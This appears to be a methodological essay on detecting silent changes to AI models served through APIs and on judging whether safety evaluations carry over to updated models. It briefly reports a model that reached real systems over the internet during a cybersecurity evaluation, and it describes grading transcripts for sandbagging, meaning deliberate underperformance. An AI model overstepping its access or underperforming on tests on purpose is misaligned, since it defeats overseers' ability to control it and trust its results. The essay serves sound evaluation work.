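On March 26, Anthropic released an update meant to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained of forgetfulness and repetition. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own daily use. The company needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10.

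On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Staff had tested the line for several weeks without seeing a drop in evaluation scores. During the investigation, they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one of these, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the line in place. Anthropic removed it on April 20.

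Anyone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the default settings between March 4 and April 20 could have met five different configurations:

- medium effort
- medium effort with the bug
- high effort with the bug
- high effort alone
- high effort with the new line in the prompt

An evaluator who set the effort explicitly would have avoided the first change. An ordinary benchmark run would probably have missed the bug, because benchmarks seldom leave a session idle for an hour.

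### Older evidence of drift

Complaints that a model has got worse go back at least to 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. Critics objected that the study confused changes in behaviour with changes in capability. If a model starts putting formatting marks around the programs it writes, a test that runs the raw output will fail them, even though the programs are as good as before. The study also compared dated releases that OpenAI had labelled as different, so it didn't show a model changing under a fixed name.

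The objection matters less for monitoring, because an evaluator halfway through a test needs to know whether anything has changed, and can work out afterwards whether the change affected capability. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which recounts the study, reports that the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when the researchers asked again. An evaluator has to measure that background rate first, or they will mistake ordinary variation for drift.

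Later work has looked at model names that providers can redirect to a different model. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through one such name twice in 2026, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek's name deepseek-chat led to a succession of models through ten documented releases in 19 months. They also scored nine model developers on how well they disclose changes made after release. Eight kept a changelog, but fewer than half documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions. One person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence. A changelog is therefore worth reading every day during a study, but the model may have changed even if the changelog is empty.

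### Running a sentinel set

A sentinel set is a fixed group of tasks that the evaluator reruns to detect changes in the served model. The evaluator runs it several times before the study to learn how much the results vary, then at regular intervals during the study, and once more at the end. If the last run agrees with the first, the study's result is much more likely to describe a single test item.

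The sentinel tasks should go through the same account, platform, settings and scaffold as the main tasks, since Claude users on Google's cloud were almost unaffected by the 2025 bugs. Mixing them in among the main tasks also helps, so that they run on the same servers at the same times of day. Some tasks should need long answers, because the stray Thai characters that one of those bugs produced would rarely have appeared in a short multiple-choice reply. If the study pauses and resumes sessions, it should do the same with the sentinel tasks.

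Tasks that the model always passes or always fails are of little use for detecting changes. Suppose a change lowers the log-odds of a right answer by 0.2. The pass rate would fall from 50% to 45% on one task, but only from 98% to 97.6% on an easier one. Detecting the change would take about 1,600 answers each before and after it with tasks like the first, and about 18,000 each with tasks like the second.

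Exact answer keys are preferable to a model as grader, because the grader can also change. For cases where only a model can grade, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes that the evaluator keep a fixed set of answers that people have already marked and have the grader mark them again at regular intervals. Changes to the tested model cannot affect these saved answers, so if the gap between the grader's marks and the human ones shifts, the grader has changed. In Li's experiments, the method detected the replacement of one Gemini model with another as grader in all 60 runs. Instructing the grader to be stricter was harder to diagnose, because it also made the tested system look worse. The method attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 such runs. The grader has to mark the saved answers often enough to reveal a change in the grader before the main monitor attributes it to the tested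 model.

### How small a change a sentinel set can detect

Suppose the evaluator uses one random sample of tasks before the change and another after it, and the pass rate falls from p₁ to p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% level, the number of tasks in each sample is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 80% to 77%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.177 = 0.337 and the squared difference is 0.0009, so n is about 2,900. With only 100 tasks in each sample, the fall would have to be about 18 points to be detected. This is why a small sentinel set can reveal only large changes, and how Anthropic's evaluations could miss a real loss of a few points for weeks.

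Most of the noise in this calculation comes from the luck of which tasks land in which sample. Running the same tasks both times removes it. The formula then becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / d²

where d is the fall in the pass rate and q is the share of tasks whose result differs between the two runs.

| Comparison, for a fall of 3 points | q | Tasks needed in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated samples | 34% | About 2,900 |
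| Same tasks, half of them coin flips for the model | 25% | About 2,200 |
| Same tasks, nearly all with a steady result | 5% | About 440 |

Pairing helps most when the model is consistent. The last row slightly overstates this benefit, because a small change in the model is less likely to move the score on steady tasks by 3 points. The evaluator can also roughly halve the number of tasks per check by running the set many times before the study, when there is more time, because once the baseline is precise, only the new run adds noise.

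Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed and the evaluator tests at the 5% level every day for 20 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the checks are independent. Li tried the common practice of running a new test after every observation and got a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. Dividing the 5% among the 20 checks keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, but each check then needs about 1.9 times as many tasks.

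Li's alternative lets the evaluator check for changes as often as they like. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the model normally passes 80% of the sentinel tasks, and the evaluator draws them at random, starting with a stake of 1. Each failure multiplies the stake by 1.4 and each pass multiplies it by 0.9. While the pass rate is still 80%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the stake doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the pass rate falls to 60%, the stake reaches 20 after about 42 tasks on average.

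Detecting a fall to 77% would take smaller bets and about 1,100 tasks. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring in general as a trade-off between false alarms and delay, and no choice of bets avoids it.

### Detecting a change from one token

The answer to a task gives very little information about the model's probabilities. Suppose a change lowers the probability of Canberra from 66.5% to 65%. An evaluator who only counts correct answers would need about 15,700 answers from before the change and as many from after it to detect the change. If the provider returns log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities, the same change lowers the value from −0.408 to −0.431. When the server's noise is around 0.01, about three requests before and three after are enough.

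Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a monitor. It repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output. It averages each returned token's log-probability over the requests in each period, then takes the mean absolute difference between the two periods across all the tokens. As in the two-sample test of endpoints, shuffling the requests between periods shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. In tests on open-weight models, the monitor could detect a single step of further training. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for rerunning 100 algebra questions.

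The team monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody confirmed the changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't answer. The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a two-week study of one endpoint would have about a 3% chance of encountering a change, and a three-month study about 19%.

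*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes from text alone, with sensitivity similar to that of methods that use log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. The method uses prompts for which the two best tokens have practically equal scores. At a temperature of 1, raising one of the scores by 0.01 changes its token's probability from 50% to 50.25%, which is too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the same shift changes it from 50% to 99.995%, so the other token almost never appears.

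The method has three steps:

1. Send many random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those that get more than one answer.
2. Ask five of these prompts 50 times each to record which answers are possible.
3. Ask each prompt three more times at every check and compare the answers with the record.

In the same kind of laboratory test, this method detected small changes about as well as log-probabilities did, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the best earlier text-only method. Over 23 days, it flagged lasting changes on eight of 53 commercial endpoints. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Eight changes in 23 days would be about 2.4 per endpoint per year, well above the earlier rate, although the team had mostly picked cheap endpoints, which may change more often.

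These monitors compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't establish that it served the right model to begin with. That requires a comparison with reference weights, as in *API-TAIL*. They also can't tell a new model from new inference software, and they may miss a fault that affects few requests. In August 2025, 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server. At that rate, a monitor that sends one request an hour would have an 18% chance of reaching that server on a given day. At 16%, the chance would be 98%, but the faulty answers would still be a minority of those averaged.

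Neither method suits the newest Claude models well. In March 2025 Anthropic's service returned no log-probabilities, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that API version 2026-10-21 rejects any request that sets the temperature, so evaluators of those models have to rely on sentinel tasks. They should also check the provider's terms, since Abraham and Bucknall concluded that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or have clauses on competing products that could cover it.

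### Results on either side of a change

When a monitor raises an alarm, the evaluator should first repeat the check and then look for causes in their own setup, such as an updated package or a new version of the scaffold. Next, they should check the provider's changelog and status page and the model name returned with each response, and run the same sentinel tasks on another platform. If the change is real, results from before and after it belong to different test items, so the evaluator shouldn't average them.

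Suppose a study has 500 tasks and the provider changes the model after the first 300. The original version passes 180 of its 300 tasks (60%), and the new version passes 100 of the remaining 200 (50%). The pooled score of 56% describes neither version. The separate scores are usable if the tasks ran in random order, although each has a larger standard error (2.8 and 3.5 points) than the full study would have had. If the evaluator ran the easy tasks first, the 10-point gap may come entirely from task difficulty. Random order takes almost no effort and is worth adopting for this reason alone.

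Often nobody knows exactly when the change happened, only that it was between the last normal sentinel run and the first abnormal one. Every result from that interval is doubtful. With weekly checks, an evaluator could lose half of a two-week study, and with daily checks about a fourteenth of it.

What to do next depends on the kind of change:

- **A new version has replaced the old one for good.** The evaluator can rerun the early tasks on the new version to get one complete result, and report the partial result for the old one separately.
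- **The provider has fixed a fault.** The evaluator should rerun the affected tasks, because the faulty setup no longer exists and few readers will care how it scored. The original answers should stay in the archive, and the report should mention the replacement.
- **The provider won't explain, or denies any change.** The evaluator can report the scores with and without the doubtful results. If the conclusion is the same either way, the uncertainty does little harm.

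Results from a faulty period are especially suspect when the claim is that a model can't do something dangerous. A model that loses its own reasoning on every turn will fail long tasks it could otherwise do, so the evaluator should not count those failures as evidence that it lacks the ability.

### What can stand in for a reserve sample

A laboratory keeps part of each batch for reanalysis. No single thing serves this purpose for an AI model, but four things together come close.

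| What to keep | What it allows later | What it can't provide |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, with the software that ran them | New runs, on old or new tasks | Results identical to those of a commercial endpoint |
| A developer's promise to preserve closed weights | New runs, if the developer agrees | Access as of right |
| Full transcripts | Regrading, and searches for refusals, cheating or faults | Answers to anything the evaluator didn't ask |
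| Container images | The same tasks, tools and scaffold | Anything without a model to run in them |

Open weights are easy to archive. An 800-gigabyte model fits on one ordinary disk, and an evaluator can use the manifest hash to check years later that the copy is intact. Keeping a copy is safer than keeping a link, because the uploader can delete the model. Abraham and Bucknall found only one commercial host, Replicate, that comes close to offering a reserve sample. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can go back to exactly the same files.

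Transcripts are the most useful thing to keep for a closed model, because the evaluator has full control over them. They should record every prompt, answer, tool call and returned model name with its time, plus log-probabilities where the provider offers them. The volume is manageable, since five runs of 500 tasks at a million tokens per task come to 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 10 gigabytes of text.

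Stored transcripts can let developers discover incidents months after a test. In 2026, Anthropic was searching old cybersecurity evaluations for cases in which a model had reached real systems over the internet. In August it found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed, which showed a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It could not have discovered the incident if it had kept only scores. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Transcripts of dangerous-capability tests can contain dangerous material, so they need the same protection as the tasks.

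### What a retirement takes away

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and it now gives little more than that. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it stopped serving the model on November 30, 14 months after release. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for exactly a year. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, 60 days after the announcement. It promises to keep its newest models available for at least a year after release. Requests to a retired Claude model fail with an error, which is better for evaluators than Google's practice of redirecting requests for some old model names to newer models.

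Google promises only two weeks' notice before it removes preview models, according to its guide. OpenAI's notice can be longer. It told developers on June 2, 2026, that it would remove several image models on December 1, according to its *Deprecations* page. OpenAI drops models from ChatGPT sooner than from its API. GPT-5.1, for example, left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, but stayed available to developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

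A model's retirement date can also depend on the platform. Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's cloud listed it until September 10, as Abraham and Bucknall noted. Evaluators who miss a deadline should check other clouds, though any results they get there will come from a different serving stack.

After a company retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat a disputed run or try a better scaffold on it. Retirement also makes comparisons harder. If an evaluator corrects an error in a benchmark in December 2026, they can't rerun Sonnet 4.5 to update its old score, and regrading the transcripts helps only if the error was in the marking. Anthropic lists the loss of access for ongoing and comparative studies among the downsides of retirement.

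An evaluator who receives a retirement notice therefore has about two months to finish any work that needs the live model. The best use of that time is probably to run the old model and its successor side by side on the current version of the tasks, several times each, so that later scores can be compared with the successor's and, through it, with the old model's. This is also the last chance to ask the developer for the checkpoint's hash.

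A provider can remove a request setting while the model is still available. Anyone who recorded a temperature of 0 for a Claude model now has to use an API version older than October 2026 to repeat the run, so the API version belongs in the record.

### Promises to preserve closed weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that these steps went beyond anything other AI labs had done.

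The promise covers storage but not access. Anthropic hopes to make past models available again at some point, and it has done so for one, Claude Opus 3. It retired that model in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of claude.ai and, on request, through the API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company says it intends to grant requests liberally but makes no similar commitment for other models.

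The wording may also leave out versions that matter to evaluators. Anthropic ran much of its biology testing for Mythos 5.1 on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It never released that snapshot, and it is unclear whether a few weeks of testing count as significant internal use. An evaluator who tests such a variant should name it in a request that the developer preserve it. The developer would also have to keep the inference software and system prompts.

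### Weights held by a third party

A developer's promise ends if the company fails, and it leaves the company in sole control of evidence that might later count against it. An independent custodian would remove both weaknesses. In a forum post, *Proposal*, one developer asked Google to consider something like this for Gemini 2.5. The post combined escrow, meaning deposit with a third party, with releasing the weights under a licence for research and preservation.

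Security is the main argument against keeping the model after the test. Every additional copy gives thieves another target, and a custodian holding models from several developers would be an especially attractive one. A stolen copy would also lack the public version's filters, and it would be just as capable after the model is retired. This objection weakens over time, because an attacker gains very little from stealing a retired model once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight one.

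Cost is a weaker argument against keeping the model, because storing weights is cheap. Serving them is expensive, and Anthropic reports that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. But a reserve sample only has to be usable in the rare case that somebody disputes a result. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* suggested that starting an old model once a month would take negligible computing power, but conceded that reinstalling its software could cost more. For a model spread over many chips, reinstallation may well be the larger expense.

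Encryption would partly address the security objection. The custodian could store an encrypted copy while someone else, perhaps a regulator, held the key, so a thief would have to steal both. The two parties would need rules for when to decrypt the model, such as after a court order or the developer's bankruptcy, and a secure place to run it afterwards.

Escrow gives more protection than most evaluation results justify. A published hash of the checkpoint, complete transcripts and a written right to one rerun within a stated period would settle most disputes at little cost. Escrow makes more sense when a government relies on a result to allow or block a model's release, because a dispute may arise years later and the developer would have a strong interest in the outcome.

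## Deciding whether a result still holds for a changed model

Developers have often changed a model by the time its evaluation is public. A toxicology laboratory has a similar problem when a new batch of its test substance arrives. The OECD expects characterization data for every batch used in a study, even if one factory made them all by the same process. The laboratory doesn't repeat the whole study for each batch, though. If a chemist shows that two batches match in identity, purity and composition, the toxicity findings normally apply to both. For extracts from medical devices, where concentration may not be a meaningful measure, OECD guidance suggests comparing repeated extracts by appearance, acidity and osmolality (the amount of dissolved material).

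Comparing two sets of weights shows whether they differ but not whether the difference matters, so evaluators have to compare the models' behaviour. They often need to do this because testing takes weeks, and developers keep training in the meantime and commonly release a different checkpoint from the one tested.

### How developers connect the tested model to the released one

According to its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and bases its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. That trend helps justify running the weapons tests on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. A trend is good evidence when ability grows smoothly. If successive snapshots score 40, 43 and 45, for example, a score of 46 for the release model would fit the trend.

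Refusals can change much more abruptly. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before its release on November 17, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants that shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. In one, OpenAI had switched off the filters around the model, leaving only the model's own refusals. This variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

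SecureBio received its first access on October 26 and updated configurations on November 6. A refusal score from October would therefore have been out of date before the launch. The capability scores probably remained valid for longer.

A second argument for applying a result to another product is that the two share the same weights. In June, Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved and wrote that Fable 5's level of alignment "will be similar", since the underlying model is the same. This holds for requests that Fable 5 answers itself. The Mythos result doesn't apply when Fable 5's filters pass a request to Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had found a similar level of misbehaviour in Opus 4.8, so the conclusion probably still holds.

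Developers also argue that a new model is weaker than one they have already assessed. Anthropic concluded in May that Opus 4.8 did not exceed the capabilities of its most capable model, and used the same reasoning for Claude Sonnet 5 in June. This reasoning supports claims about what a model can do, provided that the weaker model has safeguards suited to its wider availability, but not claims about what it tends to do. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

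Models released together can also differ. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, below High. The two had the same ratings for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supplements an older model's card with separate tests of GPT-6.1 Terra's refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, hallucinations and alignment. Repeating these tests is sensible because one model can't be assumed to share another's tendencies.

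### What carries over after each kind of change

| Change | Results that usually carry over | Results that need new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Further post-training | Broad findings about knowledge, with some allowance for a rise | Refusals, honesty, agentic skill, anything close to a threshold |
| Quantization | Upper limits on ability, measured at full precision | Exact scores, and refusals of borderline requests |
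| New system prompt | Limits on ability from tests that tried many prompts | Refusals, and performance in ordinary use |
| New scaffold or tools | Scores on short questions that need neither | Agentic scores, especially failures |
| Updated filters | Ability measured with the filters off | Jailbreak resistance, wrongly blocked requests, the product's overall score |
| Outside fine-tuning of open weights | High scores, as a rough guide to what the model still knows | Refusals, and every claim that the model can't do something |

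Post-training is the hardest case because the term covers very different kinds of training. A few hours of training on tone may not change a model's abilities, while a long round of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, can teach it new skills. The developer should state which kind of post-training it did, since outsiders can't tell from the words "updated version".

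Quantization seldom adds ability, so a model that fails a task at full precision will probably also fail it after quantization. Scores can still rise slightly, as when the quantized Llama 3 70B in the earlier comparison scored 3.6 points higher than the original on science questions. A failure on a 4-bit endpoint, however, is weak evidence that the full-precision model would fail, and a thief would take the full-precision weights.

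A model that failed a test can succeed with a new scaffold, even if the model itself hasn't changed. For example, a new scaffold tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score. In September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card describing "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A test that stopped the model after an hour is little evidence of what it can do in an agent that runs continuously.

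Filters can change within days of a release. Anthropic revised its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, partly to reflect the changed safeguard on language-model development. It noted in the revision that certain model welfare findings concerned the earlier version. This is a good way to handle a superseded result, because readers can still see the finding and know which configuration it describes.

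A developer can't test every model that outsiders make by fine-tuning downloaded weights, but before publishing the weights it can fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks and test it. If the model still can't do a task, that finding also applies to models that outsiders fine-tune with no more effort than the developer used.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the old version of a model solves 42% of 300 tasks and the new version solves 45% of another 300. Two equally capable versions would differ by 3 points or more about 46% of the time by chance, so a standard significance test would find no significant difference. This does not show that the versions are equally capable, because the test may have been too small to detect a real change. With only 20 tasks for each version, even a jump from 40% to 60% would not be significant. A developer who relied on this kind of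 test could therefore pass it more easily by running fewer tasks.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the person claiming that nothing important has changed. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest change that would leave the conclusion intact, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual tool is a 90% interval for the difference d between the two pass rates:

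d ± 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here the square root is √(0.2436/300 + 0.2475/300), or about 4.05 points, so the interval is 3 ± 6.7, from −3.7 to 9.7 points. If the margin is 5 points, the test fails because a rise of 9 points is still plausible.

For a dangerous capability, only the upper end of the interval matters, because a drop in ability doesn't weaken the safety claim. The method then has at most about a 5% chance of passing a model whose true ability has risen by the margin or more. For a product customers rely on, a drop matters too, so the whole interval has to lie between −5 and 5.

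Giving both versions the same tasks narrows the interval, as it does for a sentinel set. If b is the share of tasks that only the new version solves and c the share that only the old one solves, then d = b − c, and the interval becomes

d ± 1.645 × √((b + c − d²)/n)

The table applies both formulas to the same 3-point rise, which is 9 tasks out of 300. The last column gives the number of tasks needed to rule out a 5-point rise if the observed difference stays at 3 points.

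| Design | 90% interval with 300 tasks per version | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | −3.7 to 9.7 | About 3,300 |
| Same tasks, 75 with different results (42 gained, 33 lost) | −1.7 to 7.7 | About 1,700 |
| Same tasks, 33 with different results (21 gained, 12 lost) | −0.1 to 6.1 | About 740 |
| Same tasks, 15 with different results (12 gained, 3 lost) | 0.9 to 5.1 | About 330 |

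In the last row, the new version is almost certainly better, because the interval is entirely above zero. With 400 tasks the interval would run from 1.2 to 4.8, and the evaluator could report that the model had improved by less than the margin. Running each task several times and comparing the average pass rates also helps, because fewer results then differ by luck.

The evaluator should plan for more than the minimum number of tasks. If the two versions are equally capable, testing them on different tasks takes about 1,200 tasks per version for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point rise. Testing both on the same tasks takes about 270 if their results differ on 11% of them.

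The margin should be based on the claim and written down before anyone sees the scores. Anthropic's card has a relevant example, although the test changed rather than the model. Anthropic rebuilt a virology test that includes images and judged the new version to be on a par with the old one, without giving a margin. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and then 0.59, so their order reversed. Both models beat the average expert, who scored 0.221, on either version, but which model is better depends on the version used. Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 on the new version therefore can't be compared with the old scores closely enough to rank the models.

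Sometimes an evaluator doesn't need to show that the old and new versions are equivalent. If the worrying score is 60% and the new version scores 45% on 300 tasks, its upper confidence limit is about 50%, so it falls below the threshold whatever the old version scored. But when a score is close to the threshold, even a tiny change in the model could move the next version across it. Mythos 5.1, for example, scored 0.81 on one long virology task where Anthropic's benchmark for notable capability is 0.80.

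Small changes can also add up. If a developer updates a model five times, and each update adds 3 points and passes a test that allows a 5-point change from the previous version, the final version scores 15 points higher than the original. Each new version should therefore be compared with the last version that had a full evaluation.

### Rules on renewed testing

The EU's rules allow a form of carry-over from one model to another. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a provider may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter concerns systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control.

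The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. The provider must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
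2. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
3. No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

A provider that meets these conditions does not have to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped.

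The second condition resembles an equivalence test that checks only for increases, but the Code doesn't define "negligible". It allows minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and it asks for a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error. In the example, the difference between 45% and 42% would be hard to defend as negligible when the interval for that difference reaches 9.7 points. The word "all" makes the condition stricter. A model exactly as capable as its reference, with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent benchmarks, will pass all ten 11% of the time. To meet the condition, providers will need either large benchmarks or a lenient reading of the Code.

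Samwald and colleagues also list events that require an updated risk report. These include serious incidents, evidence that earlier tests were inaccurate, and material changes from further post-training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. If a deliberate change triggers the update, the provider must finish the full assessment before releasing the change, though it can reuse earlier parts that are still appropriate. The provider must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. Evaluators could usefully do the same for their results, since the person who ran a test is best placed to know which changes would invalidate it.

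The European Commission's guidelines, which METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes, treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model with one continuing life cycle. Two snapshots that EU law counts as one model can therefore be separate test items in an evaluation report. This definition doesn't excuse the provider from testing later versions, because the duty to assess risk lasts for the whole life cycle.

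METR wrote its draft for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the EU Code, and doesn't present it as a recommendation. Under the draft, the developer runs light, possibly automated tests at each doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), at the end of each post-training phase, and just before the model gets new tools or new teams get access. The developer runs a full assessment before release, after any material change, and at least every six months for the most capable models, with a few exceptions.

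Anthropic's framework leaves more to judgment. Under the version adopted in February 2026, the company must discuss how a "significantly more capable" model affects its last company-wide risk report, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of a system card. Anthropic also reserves the right to skip expensive work, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people, for models that don't advance the frontier, because it expects that the results would be unlikely to change the assessment. That is plausible for a small model well behind the leader, but it assumes that the model is behind, which the skipped trials might have tested.

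### Full retesting or a bridging test

One reason to test every release in full is that problems turn up where nobody thought to look. Outside testing shortly before launch showed OpenAI that a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra had stopped refusing. Gradual progress is another reason to test in full. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the new model falls short of the company's higher biology threshold, but complains that nobody outside knows what score would have crossed it. He doubts that a method based on modest step-by-step comparisons will catch a sudden jump in advance.

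The main argument against evaluating every changed model from scratch is that time and specialists are limited. Anthropic released at least eight models from May 28, 2026 (Opus 4.8) to November 9 (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2), counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one. That is about one every three and a half weeks. At the EU Code's suggested minimum of 20 working days each, evaluating eight models in a row would take 160 working days, and the period contained about 118. Teams can work in parallel, but specialists are scarce. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, worked for 16 hours on a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent experts then graded the plans. Repeating that every few weeks would exhaust the supply of suitable people, and those who came back would already know the task.

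A bridging test is a middle course. Drug regulators use the term "bridging study" for a smaller trial that lets them apply existing results to a new population. For a model, it could work like this:

1. Start from the last fully tested version and confirm that it is still available, with its configuration record.
2. List what changed, and write down the margin for each claim that has to carry over.
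3. Run both versions on the same tasks with the same scaffold, choosing tasks of middling difficulty and those the change is most likely to affect.
4. Repeat the refusal and jailbreak tests in full, since they go out of date fastest.
5. Read the transcripts wherever the results diverge sharply.
6. Do the full evaluation if any interval crosses its margin, if the new version succeeds at a dangerous task the old one always failed, or if six months have passed.

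Anthropic did something like the fifth step for Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its account of drawing 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. Another model graded them for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious cases. Staff also examined sharp score drops between earlier and later checkpoints. A score can fall because a model has lost an ability or because it has started to refuse to use it or to hide it, and an equivalence test that checks only for rises would pass the model either way.

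A bridging test can detect improvement only if its tasks leave room for higher scores. Anthropic judged that its test of influence campaigns was probably saturated, meaning that models already score too close to the top for further gains to show. If so, a successor would pass a comparison on that test however much it had improved. The evaluator should drop saturated tasks or replace them with harder ones, and run the old version on the replacements too.

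Bridging suits a new filter, a copy with rounded weights or a light round of post-training, but it is a poor substitute for a full evaluation of a new flagship model. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as better at coding and reasoning. A company that advertises such gains can hardly ask regulators to accept that the model is no more capable in dangerous uses of those skills.

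## Writing the record and judging one

A configuration record lists everything needed to identify a test item and rebuild it. The evaluator should start the record before the first run by writing down the planned values, then update each entry to the value used. Any difference between the planned and actual values is a deviation and has to be explained in the report.

### A completed record

The record below describes an invented test of an agent that repairs software. The test is meant to estimate how often a customer of the public service would get a working fix for a bug in an unfamiliar Python project. "Observed" means the evaluator set, measured or logged the entry. "Stated" means the developer supplied it and the evaluator couldn't check it. "Unknown" means the evaluator asked or looked and found no answer.

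| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model name requested | example-model-2-2026-09-18 | Observed |
| Model name returned | Same name on all 41,212 calls | Observed |
| Checkpoint | ex2-0918, manifest hash 9f3c[…], signed statement of 17 November | Stated |
| Relation to the public model | Same checkpoint as the release of 22 September | Stated |
| Access | Developer's own API, version 2026-10-01, account 4471 | Observed |
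| Number format | 8-bit conversion | Stated |
| Hardware and inference software | Developer declined to say | Unknown |
| Dates | 3 to 7 November 2026 | Observed |
| Check on arrival | 81% on 100 public exam questions, against 83% in the developer's report | Observed |
| Checks for changes | 40 sentinel tasks on 3, 5 and 7 November: 24, 25 and 23 solved | Observed |
| Safeguards | Same filters as the public service, refusal training in the weights | Stated |
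| Refusals | 4 of 360 attempts, counted as failures | Observed |
| System prompt | 212 words, full text in annex A | Observed |
| Text the provider adds | Hidden prompt and chat template not disclosed | Unknown |
| Temperature and top-p | Not sent, provider's defaults not disclosed | Unknown |
| Reasoning effort | High | Observed |
| Retained reasoning | Provider keeps the model's reasoning between calls | Stated |
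| Limits per attempt | 2 million tokens, 150 steps, 90 minutes; 23 attempts reached the token limit and none the others | Observed |
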